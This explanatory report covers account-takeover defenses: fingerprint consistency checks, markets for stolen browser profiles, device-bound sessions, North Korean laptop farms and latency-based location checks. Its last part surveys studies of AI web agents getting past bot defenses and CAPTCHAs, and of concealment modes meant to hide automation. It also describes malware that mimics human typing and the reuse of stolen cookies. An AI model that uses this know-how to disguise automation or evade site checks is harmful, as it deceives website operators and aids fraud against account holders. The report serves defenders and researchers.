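A service that can't verify a browser fingerprint can still check whether its parts are consistent. If a browser reports one version of Chrome but has the internal features of another, part of the fingerprint is probably false.

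In *Browser Polygraph*, Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues (2024) tested a program that compares each browser's stated identity with a few features that differ between browser versions. Each comparison took about six milliseconds. At a large financial company, the program flagged 897 of some 205,000 sessions from logged-in users. The company linked 2% of the flagged sessions to a suspected account takeover within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions. Among the sessions with the highest risk scores, the figure was 5.83%.

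A flag was therefore informative, but most takeovers did not trigger one. Based on the percentages, the program flagged about 18 of roughly 880 takeovers, or about 2%. It did much better on the kind of deception it was built to detect. The researchers created 53 false profiles with four browsers made for impersonation, and the program caught 41 of them, with rates from 67% to 84% depending on the browser. They excluded products that switch to a genuine browser engine matching the claimed identity, because this method can't reliably detect them.

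Kalantari and colleagues concede that the attack by Lin and colleagues could in theory get past their program, although the 2022 version would need an update to copy the features the program checks. A complete copy of a real device's fingerprint contains no contradictions to detect. One of the tax sites that Lin and colleagues deceived already compared the browser's languages, screen measurements and stated type with one another, but the copied values passed because they all came from the same laptop.

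In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) reduced the bot traffic that evaded two commercial detectors by 45% to 48%, while passing 96.84% of requests from real users. Those bots had altered their fingerprints to look like ordinary visitors, often producing combinations that no real device would have. They were not copying one person's computer, so these results also don't settle how well detectors can catch a copied fingerprint.

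Newer tests examine how the browser behaves instead of the details it sends about itself. *Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly* (2025) reports a method that distinguishes Chrome from Edge even when the browser sends a false identity, with a false-positive rate below 1%. This would make it harder to pass off one make of browser as another, but it would not expose an attacker who uses the same make as the victim.

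## Markets that sell stolen user profiles

An attacker who copies fingerprints the way Lin and colleagues did has to lure each victim to a fake page, and gets one reading of one browser. Criminals can also buy this data. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) examined an invitation-only Russian platform that sold a person's passwords, cookies and device data together as a *user profile*. They called the business *impersonation as a service* and withheld the platform's name to reduce the risk of retaliation.

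### What the buyer gets

The stolen data comes from *infostealers*, malicious programs that copy login data from an infected computer and send it to their operators. A profile on the platform could include passwords the victim had typed or saved, data for reproducing the browser's fingerprint, and session cookies. A website sets a *session cookie* after a successful login so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who presents a copy while it is valid may appear to be logged in already. The site then doesn't require a password or a second factor, and a gate that scores logins doesn't run because no login takes place. According to Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), these cookies often stay valid for a long time, even when the owner isn't using the service.

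Leaked passwords and phished browser fingerprints go out of date, but malware that stays on a computer can send an update when the victim changes a password or installs a new browser version. It also monitors every service the victim uses. The platform also supplied software that made the buyer's browser present the victim's data, so the buyer needed no malware and no contact with the victim.

Because a profile covers several services, its buyer can also get past some extra checks. If a shop emails a one-time code and the profile includes the password to the victim's mailbox, the buyer may be able to read the code.

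### What raised the price

By March 2020, Campobasso and Allodi had recorded about 262,000 profiles from 213 countries and territories. Half cost $5 or less, and the most expensive cost $96. About 12% had no browser data, which made them useless for this kind of impersonation.

For a random sample of about 5% of the profiles, the researchers also noted which accounts each one included. The accounts explained most of the differences in price. Among profiles with the same number of accounts, access to a cryptocurrency service added about $10, a bank or payment service about $6, and a shopping site about $3. Profiles from richer countries cost more, largely because they more often included payment and shopping accounts. The number of cookies made no significant difference to the price.

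Just 4.3% of profiles had a fingerprint read directly from the victim's device, which added only about a dollar to the price. For the others, the platform could generate a fingerprint from the rest of the stolen data. The researchers bought nothing for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test how well either kind of fingerprint worked.

### What buyers chose

List prices show only what sellers hope to get. In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) studied what people bought by following the same platform for 161 days in the first half of 2021. The platform delisted each profile after its sale, so the researchers counted a profile as sold if it disappeared and did not return. In a sample of 11,357 advertised profiles, 1,193 sold within a day.

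Scaling this up to the whole platform gave an estimated 20,000 to 28,000 sales, worth between $540,000 and $715,000. The study also reports sales of up to about 700 profiles and $4,000 a day. The 700 must be a peak, because even the higher estimate averages only about 174 sales a day. The $4,000 is roughly the average daily revenue under that estimate.

Buyers strongly preferred North American victims, whose profiles made up 12% of those on offer but 35% of those sold. European profiles made up 62% of those on offer but 44% of those sold, so a North American profile was about four times as likely to sell. Buyers also wanted fresh data. Of the sales researchers saw in the six days after a profile appeared, 58% came on the first day.

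The accounts in a profile strongly affected its price but had little effect on whether it sold. In a statistical model of the sales, the browser and its cookies accounted for about 40% of the explained variation, the operating system 17%, the wealth of the victim's country 9%, and the types of account only 6%. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that buyers cared more about a high chance of success than about the number of accounts they could try. Most profiles may also have contained enough accounts already. However, the model explained only 28% of the variation in sales, and its strongest browser predictor, Chrome, was also the browser that the seller's software was made for.

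The listings can also help defenders. They name the websites a profile has passwords for without showing the passwords, so a company can watch for its own staff login page and, if it appears, temporarily require a second factor from everyone. The company would have to act within hours because the best profiles sell quickly.

### Why three matching signals can be one piece of evidence

The risk formula multiplies one fraction per signal, which treats each match as separate evidence. That is reasonable for a stranger who can match the owner only by luck. But the browser version, language, time zone and cookies in a stolen profile all come from one computer, so they are consistent with each other and with the owner's history. Once one of them matches, the other matches give the gate almost no new evidence.

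Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 attackers have correct passwords and that a stranger has a 1% chance of matching the owner on any one signal. If the three signals are independent, the chance of matching all of them is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that 500 of the attackers have bought a complete profile. All 500 match on everything, because a single theft supplied all three signals. The chance that an attacker matches every signal is then

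$$P(\text{all } k \text{ match} \mid \text{attack}) = s + (1-s)\,m^k$$

where $k$ is the number of signals, $s$ is the share of attackers with a stolen profile (here 0.05), and $m$ is a stranger's chance of matching one signal (here 0.01).

| Signals checked | Attackers expected to match all, if signals are independent | Attackers who match all, with 500 stolen profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 595 |
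| 2 | 1 | 501 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 500 |

The second and third signals screen out strangers who matched the first by chance, but they don't stop anyone who bought a stolen profile. With three signals, an attacker is 50,000 times as likely to match as the gate calculates. A fourth signal from the same computer would lower the calculated risk further, but the same 500 attackers would still get in.

An administrator who knew $s$ could correct for this by limiting how much all the matching signals together can lower the score. But $s$ is hard to estimate and changes whenever a market grows or closes. Adding a signal that the infection doesn't supply is more useful. A network address is partly such a signal, because the buyer connects from somewhere else, and the sites in the fingerprint experiment that required a familiar address stopped the copy. Checking only the city or country adds much less, because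 the platform also offered buyers connections that imitated the victim's usual location.

### Genesis Market and the trade since

In April 2023, the FBI and the Dutch police led an international action against Genesis Market, which sold stolen fingerprints, cookies and saved logins, along with the tools to use them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the market had offered access to more than 1.5 million infected computers. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, reports in *Takedown of online market that sold stolen account credentials* that the action led to more than 100 arrests and 200 property searches in 13 countries over two days. It adds that the FBI sent hundreds of leads about prolific customers to police in other countries.

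After the seizure, the security company DarkOwl found the market's dark-web site still online on April 10, although nobody had added listings since the 7th (*Despite FBI Takedown, Genesis Market Persists on the Darknet*, 2023).

The wider trade continued. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes infostealers as a key enabler of every kind of cyberattack in 2025. It also reports that dark-web markets in general no longer last as long, and that their customers move quickly to new ones after a takedown. In a 2026 action against malware networks, the police behind Operation Endgame identified 6.4 million stolen credentials on servers they had seized. *Tracking What Works* (2026) estimates that tens of millions of devices worldwide have been infected in recent years, and attributes most infections to tricking people rather than exploiting technical flaws.

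In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta, a company that sells login services, analyzed data stolen from 5,871 infected computers. A criminal vendor had released the data free on August 2, 2026, as a sample for prospective subscribers. Of 9,829 Google session tokens in the data, 94% had not yet reached their expiry date, compared with 71% of Microsoft tokens and 29% of Anthropic tokens. These shares are upper limits on what a thief could use, because a service or an owner may end a session before it expires.

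Accounts with AI companies have themselves become targets. Abdullahi (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic Warning* that infostealers were taking logged-in browser sessions for Anthropic's Claude, which let attackers use up the allowances that victims had paid for.

### Sessions tied to a key on the device

A thief can sell an ordinary session cookie because it works on any computer. The main technical defense is to tie the session to a secret key that can't leave the owner's device. Google has built this into its Chrome browser as *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC) and is developing it as an open web standard. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how it works.

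1. When the user logs in, the browser has the computer's security chip create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip, and the website receives the public key.
2. The website issues a session cookie that expires quickly.
3. To get a new cookie, the browser has to prove that it holds the private key. The website checks the proof with the public key.

An infostealer can still copy the cookie, but the copy soon expires and the thief can't renew it. This makes the session a bound credential. Unlike a fourth copied signal, it would stop the 500 in the calculation above, because buyers don't receive it with the rest of the profile. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to follow a person from one site to another.

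Ackerman and colleagues argue that software alone can't reliably stop malware from taking cookies, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. They report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google has used DBSC, but give no figures.

By the second half of 2026, many people had a browser that supported DBSC, but few websites used it. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), DBSC became generally available in May for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and was on by default for business customers. Chrome began gradually adding it on Macs with version 147. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that his Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off a component that DBSC needs.

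Each website also has to add support for DBSC on its own servers, and Okta still considered it "early days" in its analysis of the August data. Report URI, a web service that Helme helps run, had turned DBSC on for 10% of its users. If a browser doesn't support DBSC, the session continues with an ordinary cookie. That makes it easy for a website to start using DBSC, but it leaves people with unsupported browsers as exposed as before.

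DBSC also protects a session only after it has begun. A buyer who has the victim's password can try to log in, and if the login check accepts the copied signals, DBSC will tie the new session to a key on the buyer's computer. Google is working on a way to tie a new session to a key the service already trusts, such as one on a hardware security key. Until then, a service that adopts DBSC still needs a strong check at login.

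An attacker who controls the victim's own machine is harder to stop. They can act through the browser where the owner is already logged in, and the security chip will keep proving possession of the key. Campobasso and Allodi pointed out in 2020 that someone with this much control can do most of the damage without copying a profile. Google says that DBSC reduces the risk of session theft even when malware is present, but this applies to cookies moved to another device, not to misuse on the victim's own machine.

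Tying sessions to devices should still make stolen profiles harder to sell. A seller can copy an unbound cookie in seconds, and the buyer can use it days later from another country. Misusing a bound session requires continued access to an infected computer while it is switched on, which is harder to package and sell for $5. To stop an attacker who has that access, a service needs confirmation from outside the computer. For instance, it can show the amount and recipient of a payment on the owner's phone and ask for approval there. Signed approvals apply the same idea to AI agents.

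## Remote workers who faked their location

North Korean IT workers have won remote jobs at US companies. The employer ships a genuine company laptop to an American home, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected, and the worker operates it over the internet from another country. Prosecutors call such a home a *laptop farm*. Unlike the buyer of a stolen profile, the worker doesn't have to make a foreign computer resemble someone else's.

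An employer who checked the laptop's location would have got the right answer but been wrong to assume that the employee was there too.

### How a service works out where someone is

A service can't observe a person's location over the internet. It observes something else and infers the location from it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the service then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection joins the internet | The person is at that end of the connection |
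| Location reported by the device | Where the device is, if its software reports truthfully | The person is using it there |
| Delivery address | Where the carrier left the laptop | The employee lives there and kept it |
| Working hours | When someone is active | The person works during the day, local time |

Checks on a remote worker's location usually start with the network address. A VPN hides it, and some technology companies have tested similar relays as a privacy feature, so an address in the wrong place may belong to an honest customer. Working hours are the weakest evidence, since someone in China can keep American office hours by working at night.

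Agreement among all four signals is less reassuring than it looks, because the first three come from one laptop in one house and the worker can produce the last by working nights. As with the stolen profiles, signals that share a source provide little more evidence than one signal.

### The prosecuted schemes

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. That averages about $55,000 per company, which suggests many of the jobs were short.

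When investigators searched Chapman's house in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops. She had attached notes recording which company and stolen identity went with each one. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Fortune (2025), citing court documents, reports that she filled in identity forms to make overseas workers appear to be in the United States. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

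A second large scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and affected more than 100 US companies. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He and Zhenxing Wang also set up companies with no staff or operations to make the workers seem to belong to legitimate American businesses. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One overseas participant took files covered by US arms-export rules from a California defense contractor.

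Courts have also sentenced people with smaller roles in these schemes. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* covers Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen American identities to the workers. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* covers Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot, who each hosted laptops at home and received 18-month sentences.

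| Defendant | Part in the scheme | US companies affected | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang | Managed the US helpers | More than 100 | 108 months |
| Christina Chapman | Hosted laptops in Arizona | 309 | 102 months |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted laptops in New Jersey | Same scheme as Kejia Wang | 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Sold stolen identities | 40 | 60 months |
| Erick Prince | Hosted laptops in Florida | More than 64 | 18 months |

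The trade continued while these cases went through the courts. In one week of June 2025, the FBI searched 21 known or suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, according to the Justice Department. In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, and searches at more than 40 suspected farms in Texas that yielded about 187 devices. Prosecutors allege that the two arrested men helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). The Justice Department did not answer Greig's question about whether the charges against the two men were connected to the Texas searches.

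The 2025 searches found between six and seven laptops per site, while the Texas searches found fewer than five devices per home, not all of them laptops. The difference fits the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), which reports that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose less in any one raid. Smaller farms are also harder for an employer to notice. Ninety workers behind one household connection might attract attention if companies compared records, but a house with two or three laptops looks like any other where a family works from home.

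### How employers found out

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes how KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired a fake IT worker as a software engineer after interviewing him, running background checks and verifying his references. The company became suspicious only when he began using his new laptop in unusual ways. KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* reports that the company cut off his access within 25 minutes of the first alert and that he never reached customer data.

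A keystroke delay helped Amazon detect a remote worker who had faked their location. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* relays the account that Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, gave to Bloomberg. A staffing agency had hired an administrator who was supposedly in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. Keystrokes from Arizona should have reached Amazon's servers within a few dozen milliseconds, but these took about 110. Amazon watched the account for several days and examined the job application. eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* adds that the laptop was in Arizona, but that investigators traced the traffic controlling it to China.

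The laptop's location raised no alarm at either company, but both caught the worker from how the laptop was used. The two cases can't show how often detection succeeds, because both companies have unusually strong security teams and employers that never notice such a worker have nothing to publish.

### Timing the reply

Delay can also serve as a location signal at login. *Round-trip time* is the time between a server sending a short message to a device and receiving the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts a limit on how far away the device can be:

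$$D \le \frac{v \cdot t}{2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the device, $t$ is the round-trip time, and $v$ is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The formula divides by two because the message travels both ways. A reply that arrives over fiber after 10 milliseconds must come from a device within 1,000 kilometers.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a device's location than a fast one, since the device may be far away or the network may be congested. An attacker can add delay by waiting but cannot remove the delay that distance causes.

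Round-trip time is harder to fake than a network address. Suppose an attacker 7,000 kilometers from Oslo logs in to a service there through a VPN server in the city. The login comes from a Norwegian network address, but the reply still has to travel from the attacker's own browser through the VPN. That round trip takes at least 70 milliseconds, while a customer in Oslo might need only a few. Wiefling and colleagues reason that a successful imitator would need access to "a device physically located in the target area". They also expect round-trip time to expose the relayed connections that came with stolen profiles.

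The method protects users near the server better than distant ones, because anyone closer to the server than the user can match the user's delay by waiting. A service can reduce this weakness by measuring from several places, which large websites can do with the servers they already keep near their customers.

Wiefling and colleagues tested the idea on 5.1 million Telenor login attempts in which the customer had chosen to confirm a phone number and the service had timed the phone's response. Typical delays were longer in most countries than in Norway. The difference was statistically significant for the United States, Pakistan and Bangladesh, but not for Sweden or Germany. Delays also differed between some Norwegian counties, including Viken, around Oslo, and Nordland, in the north.

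Even when average delays differ between countries, a single measurement may not be enough to locate a customer. Within a typical country the delays had a standard deviation of 290 milliseconds, more than twice the delay that exposed the worker at Amazon. The phones were on mobile networks and the service took only one reading per login, so repeated readings over a fixed line should be more reliable. The network's layout also distorted the results. Delays from Malaysia were very short because Telenor ran mobile networks there, and delays from Spain were very short only in resorts popular with Norwegians.

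The researchers then replaced the full network address with round-trip time in the risk formula, keeping the provider and country, and the formula performed almost as well. The average targeted attacker's risk score was about 70 times the average legitimate user's with the address and about 69 times with round-trip time. At a block rate of 99.9%, round-trip time led to slightly more extra checks. The result supports using round-trip time to protect privacy, since a stolen list of delays identifies people less easily than a list of addresses. It is weaker evidence about skilled imitators, because few of the failed logins included a measured delay and there were too few readings to test the real account takeovers.

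A laptop farm defeats the measurement without faking it, because it provides the nearby device that Wiefling and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to get. The server sends its message to the laptop in Arizona, which replies at once, so the measurement doesn't include the connection between the laptop and the worker in China.

Amazon's measurement worked because it evidently included the last stretch, from the worker's hands to the laptop, and because it used many more readings. If single readings vary by 290 milliseconds, the average of 1,000 independent readings varies by only about 9 milliseconds (290 divided by the square root of 1,000), so a steady extra delay becomes visible after a day's typing. An employer can collect this much data because it controls the software on its laptops, but a website that measures its visitors only at login usually can't.

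### Checking the person as well as the laptop

The FBI now advises companies that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers. It recommends what it calls "identity in depth", meaning several layers of access control and detection, with identity checks that continue throughout employment. Staff in hiring, security and management should pool what they notice, because several behaviors that each seem innocent may be suspicious together.

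One reason to repeat the checks is that an employee's access tends to grow. According to an indictment the Justice Department described in 2025, an Atlanta blockchain company hired a man who was using a stolen identity in about December 2020. Prosecutors allege that the company came to trust him with access to its funds, and that he took about $740,000 in virtual currency in March 2022, about 15 months after any check made at hiring.

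Identity checks can fail in the same way as location checks. The FBI reports that the workers pay Americans to appear on camera, sit in on interviews and submit fingerprints. According to the Justice Department, two men who pleaded guilty in Georgia had taken drug tests for workers overseas. The results were accurate, but they came from people who weren't doing the job. Repeating a check at short notice makes this harder, because the helper has to be available every time. A live conversation about the employee's recent work is even harder to delegate, because the helper has to know what the worker did.

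The FBI warns that these measures carry an "unusually high" risk of false positives that harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. It also advises against relying on lists of banned names, because the real owner of a stolen name may be looking for work.

A single test can flag far more honest employees than impostors. Suppose a company has 10,000 remote employees, ten of them impostors, and a test flags 90% of impostors and 2% of everyone else. The test would flag nine impostors and about 200 honest employees. Combining weak signals reduces this risk. If the company acts only when two independent tests of this quality both flag someone, it catches about eight impostors and wrongly acts against only about four honest employees.

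Tests of a worker's location are often not independent for a traveler. An employee who works for two weeks from a relative's house abroad has a foreign network address, a long connection delay and odd working hours, all because of one trip. Combining those signals doesn't protect her from false suspicion, so a company needs another way to clear her, such as a travel notice or a call from a manager who knows her. Someone on a slow satellite connection at home faces a similar problem every day.

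### What a location can tell an AI agent

An AI agent that handles payments or files may receive a request with a note saying it was sent from the office or the user's usual country. If the sender wrote the note, it is only a claim. If the company's network software added it, the note may be accurate about where the device is, but the employee could be somewhere else. The software could write "company laptop, connected from Ohio" instead of "employee in Ohio", so that the agent isn't given an inference about the employee's location as a fact.

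Although the agent has reason to ask for more proof when a location is unfamiliar, familiarity is a poor reason to ask for less. Suppose an honest employee's laptop is at its usual address on 90% of working days, while a laptop hosted for an impostor is there on all of them. The familiar address is then slightly more likely when the user is an impostor, so an agent that relaxed its checks for people with steady locations would relax them most often for laptop farms.

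## AI web agents and the signs of a human visitor

*Behavioral signals* come from how someone uses a computer, rather than from the computer itself. They include the keystroke delay that exposed Amazon's remote worker, how long a visitor holds each key, how the pointer moves, when the visitor pauses, and the order in which they do things.

Services use behavioral signals for two purposes. A bank can compare a session with the customer's earlier ones to judge whether the same person is at the keyboard. A ticket seller may only want to know whether the visitor is a person or a program, which requires no history of that visitor. Browsing habits can identify individuals quickly. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a two-year study of 150,000 people in which users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within 60 seconds of starting a new session.

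Websites first used CAPTCHAs to keep programs out. These were puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. When bots improved, websites began to examine mouse movements and typing as well. Researchers then learned to imitate those signals, often to train better detectors. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Acien and colleagues generated artificial mouse paths with a neural network and used them as extra training examples. Other teams did the same with keystrokes. In nearly all of this work, researchers assumed that a visitor was either a person or a bot.

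### Banking malware that typed at a human pace

Criminals have started to imitate human typing too. ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025) describes a program that lets its operators control a victim's phone remotely and make transfers in the victim's banking app. Such malware often fills in a whole field at once, which avoids typing errors but looks automated. Herodotus can enter text one character at a time with irregular pauses. ThreatFabric saw active campaigns in Italy and Brazil, and found fake login pages prepared for financial companies in the US, the UK, Turkey and Poland.

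ThreatFabric inferred the purpose of the pauses from their randomness, since a program waiting for a slow phone would not have to vary them. It does not report that any bank's check failed. It expects Herodotus to get a lower risk score from a simple test for machine-like speed than from a model of the individual customer's behavior. ThreatFabric sells fraud detection, but its reasoning is sound because typing at a human pace is much easier than typing like a particular customer. Behavior also matters more in this kind of fraud because the phone is the victim's own.

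### Twelve tools and nine protected websites

An AI web agent uses a browser to carry out tasks such as filling in forms or buying things. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested whether common defenses stop such agents. The researchers built one unprotected website and nine similar ones with different defenses. A visitor had to fill in a short form and submit it with a code that appeared only on the live page.

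The researchers tried twelve tools: three simple download programs, three programs for scripting a browser, and six AI web agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern). They ran most of the agents with more than one model or mode, which made 16 agent setups in all. They made nearly 1,450 test visits in January and February 2026, then recorded uninvited visitors from March to May.

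| Defense | Agent setups that got through, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A file asking bots to stay away | 16 |
| Blocking visitors by the software name they send | 16 |
| Anubis, which makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation | 16 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot and AI blocking | 13 |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background | 10 |
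| Both Cloudflare defenses, plus the file and name blocking | 10 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA that requires a click | 4 |
| Prosopo and Anubis, plus the file and name blocking | 4 |

OpenClaw passed all nine checks with both models the researchers tried, and Claude for Chrome passed them all with one of its two models. Anubis stopped the download programs because they can't run the calculation it requires, but an agent with a real browser can.

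The Prosopo result makes the CAPTCHA look like a stronger defense than it is. BrowserUse sometimes found the right place to click but failed to click there, and a more capable model might succeed. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing rules against getting around checks for humans, and the researchers counted each refusal as a block. In those cases the agent's own restrictions protected the website, and an attacker could choose an agent without them.

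Cloudflare's free blocking let even the simple download programs through. Fayolle and colleagues think this happened because the programs connected from university addresses with good reputations. The same programs might be blocked more often if they connected from a rented server.

### Recognizing the agents that got through

An agent that passes a defense may still leave enough evidence for a website to recognize it. Fayolle and colleagues recorded evidence at three layers of each connection:

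- the network address and its provider
- the opening message of the encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods the visitor's software supports
- the request headers, which are short descriptive lines sent with each request, and the browser properties that a page can read

They then trained a program to classify each visit as coming from a person, a scripted browser or a particular agent. They left out the download programs.

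| Evidence | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Opening of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Request headers and browser properties | 93.1% |
| All three layers | 99.3% |

The first two layers were enough to identify agents that ran in the cloud, because each company's servers had recognizable addresses or software. They were much less useful for agents on the researchers' own laptops, which shared a connection, and often a browser, with the human visitors. The third layer, browser properties, distinguished most of those agents from the humans. With all three layers, the program made about two errors in each test of 274 visits.

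That accuracy may not carry over to a public website. The researchers made all 40 human visits from two Linux laptops, and each test included only about eight of them. The program may have learned details of those laptops instead of general differences between people and agents. Forty visits are also too few to reliably reveal an error affecting one customer in a hundred, which would be a serious problem for a large shop.

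### Why concealment often backfired

Three of the agents offered modes meant to hide automation, and the researchers tested two of them, BrowserUse and Crawl4AI, with and without concealment. BrowserUse, running in the cloud, passed six or seven of the nine defenses in its ordinary mode, depending on the model, but only four with concealment on. Crawl4AI passed five in its ordinary mode, four in one concealment mode, and six in the other.

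Concealment can fail because different software produces each layer of evidence, so a tool that changes only one layer makes it contradict the others. Crawl4AI's requests, for example, gave an older browser version than the one its browser reported to the page's code. The consistency checks described earlier compare the parts of one browser fingerprint, but a website can also compare the fingerprint with the network connection and the request headers.

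A problem with BrowserUse's concealment mode was that 98% of its network addresses belonged to data centers, compared with 2% in the company's ordinary cloud mode. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether this was intentional.

The two agents that passed every defense used the researchers' ordinary Chrome browser, and neither advertises a concealment mode. An agent in a customer's own browser has a genuine fingerprint and home connection, so a consistency check may find no contradiction.

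### Recognizing agents by what they do

Unlike Fayolle and colleagues, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured behavior. In *FP-Agent*, they had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. None of the agents moved the pointer across the page; it appeared where the agent clicked. Four agents usually entered text all at once, and the other three typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly.

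A program trained on these differences had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. Browser fingerprints alone scored 0.82, partly because three of the agents produced identical fingerprints on the same computer.

Behavior was less reliable on tasks the program had not seen in training, with scores falling to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints brought them back to between 0.93 and 0.97, so a website with many kinds of pages has good reason to use both. The combined method reached full accuracy after about a minute of activity, which may be too late to stop a quick purchase.

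Website operators can sometimes identify which language model controls an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same browsing software and recorded their actions and pauses on Wikipedia and Amazon. F1 scores for identifying individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The average score across all models and tasks was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred.

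Pauses were the most informative signal for recognizing the models. Random delays made the models harder to recognize, but only until the researchers retrained the classifier on delayed sessions. The original classifier did little better than chance when the browsing software changed, so it had learned to recognize combinations of model and software. Recognition also puts users at risk, because a hostile website that identifies the model can choose a prompt injection known to work on it.

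Many detectors have no category for agents. Choudhary and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to label visitors as human or bot, and three of them each labeled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, the classifiers they retrained recognized every agent session. The test was probably too easy, though. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents did other tasks, so some of the difference may reflect the task. The useful signals also came from the software that operated the browser, so an agent built differently might not produce them.

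Kang and colleagues found that signals from one layer can distinguish visitors that look alike in another. Agents from Google and Anthropic, for example, sent almost identical requests but used the mouse and keyboard differently. A classifier that combined request timing, connection details, headers and behavior identified all six agents in the study, as well as the people and ordinary crawlers.

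Most of these agents were not trying to look human. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura et al., 2026) reports that an agent built to avoid detection passed 89% of page-access tests, although the timing between its actions remained a possible clue. The near-perfect scores therefore apply more to ordinary commercial agents than to a determined attacker.

### When a customer's assistant looks like a bot

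Honest agents also weaken behavioral signals, even if detection works perfectly. Suppose a shop gets 100 visits a day from hostile bots and can identify every automated visit. It can block all automated visits without losing any customers. If 500 customers a day then start sending AI assistants to shop for them, the same rule turns those customers away too, and five out of six visits it blocks are made for customers.

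*Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Doubao, a phone assistant that carried out tasks across several apps for its users, triggered security measures on platforms including WeChat. Many users found their accounts restricted. In the researchers' tests, classifiers recognized unmodified phone agents almost perfectly, so better detection would not have helped these users.

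A bank that models each customer's behavior has a similar problem. It should notice when Herodotus operates a customer's phone, because the typing doesn't match the customer's. But it would probably also react to an assistant that the customer had asked to pay a bill. In both cases a program is operating the customer's device, and the bank needs to know whether the customer asked it to.

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents should learn to behave like people so that platforms accept them. That might help individual users, but it would also make honest assistants harder to distinguish from malware that imitates people. Websites that still wanted to block bots would have to tighten their checks, and more human visitors would fail them.

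### Agents that sign their requests

Agents could instead identify themselves openly. A user agent string can already name an agent, but anyone can copy it. Under the Web Bot Auth proposal, the company that runs an agent creates a public and a private key and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard web address. The agent signs part of each request with the private key and includes the directory's address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. This gives the operator a bound credential, because only someone with the private key can produce the signature.

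Web Bot Auth was not yet a finished standard in late 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on it. In August, the group's own draft replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an earlier draft by Meunier and Major (2026). The September version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), was still a draft.

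Some companies had already started signing their agents' requests. Fayolle and colleagues found signatures on requests from ChatGPT Agent. According to Wang and colleagues, however, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern did not sign theirs. A website therefore can't assume that an unsigned request comes from a person.

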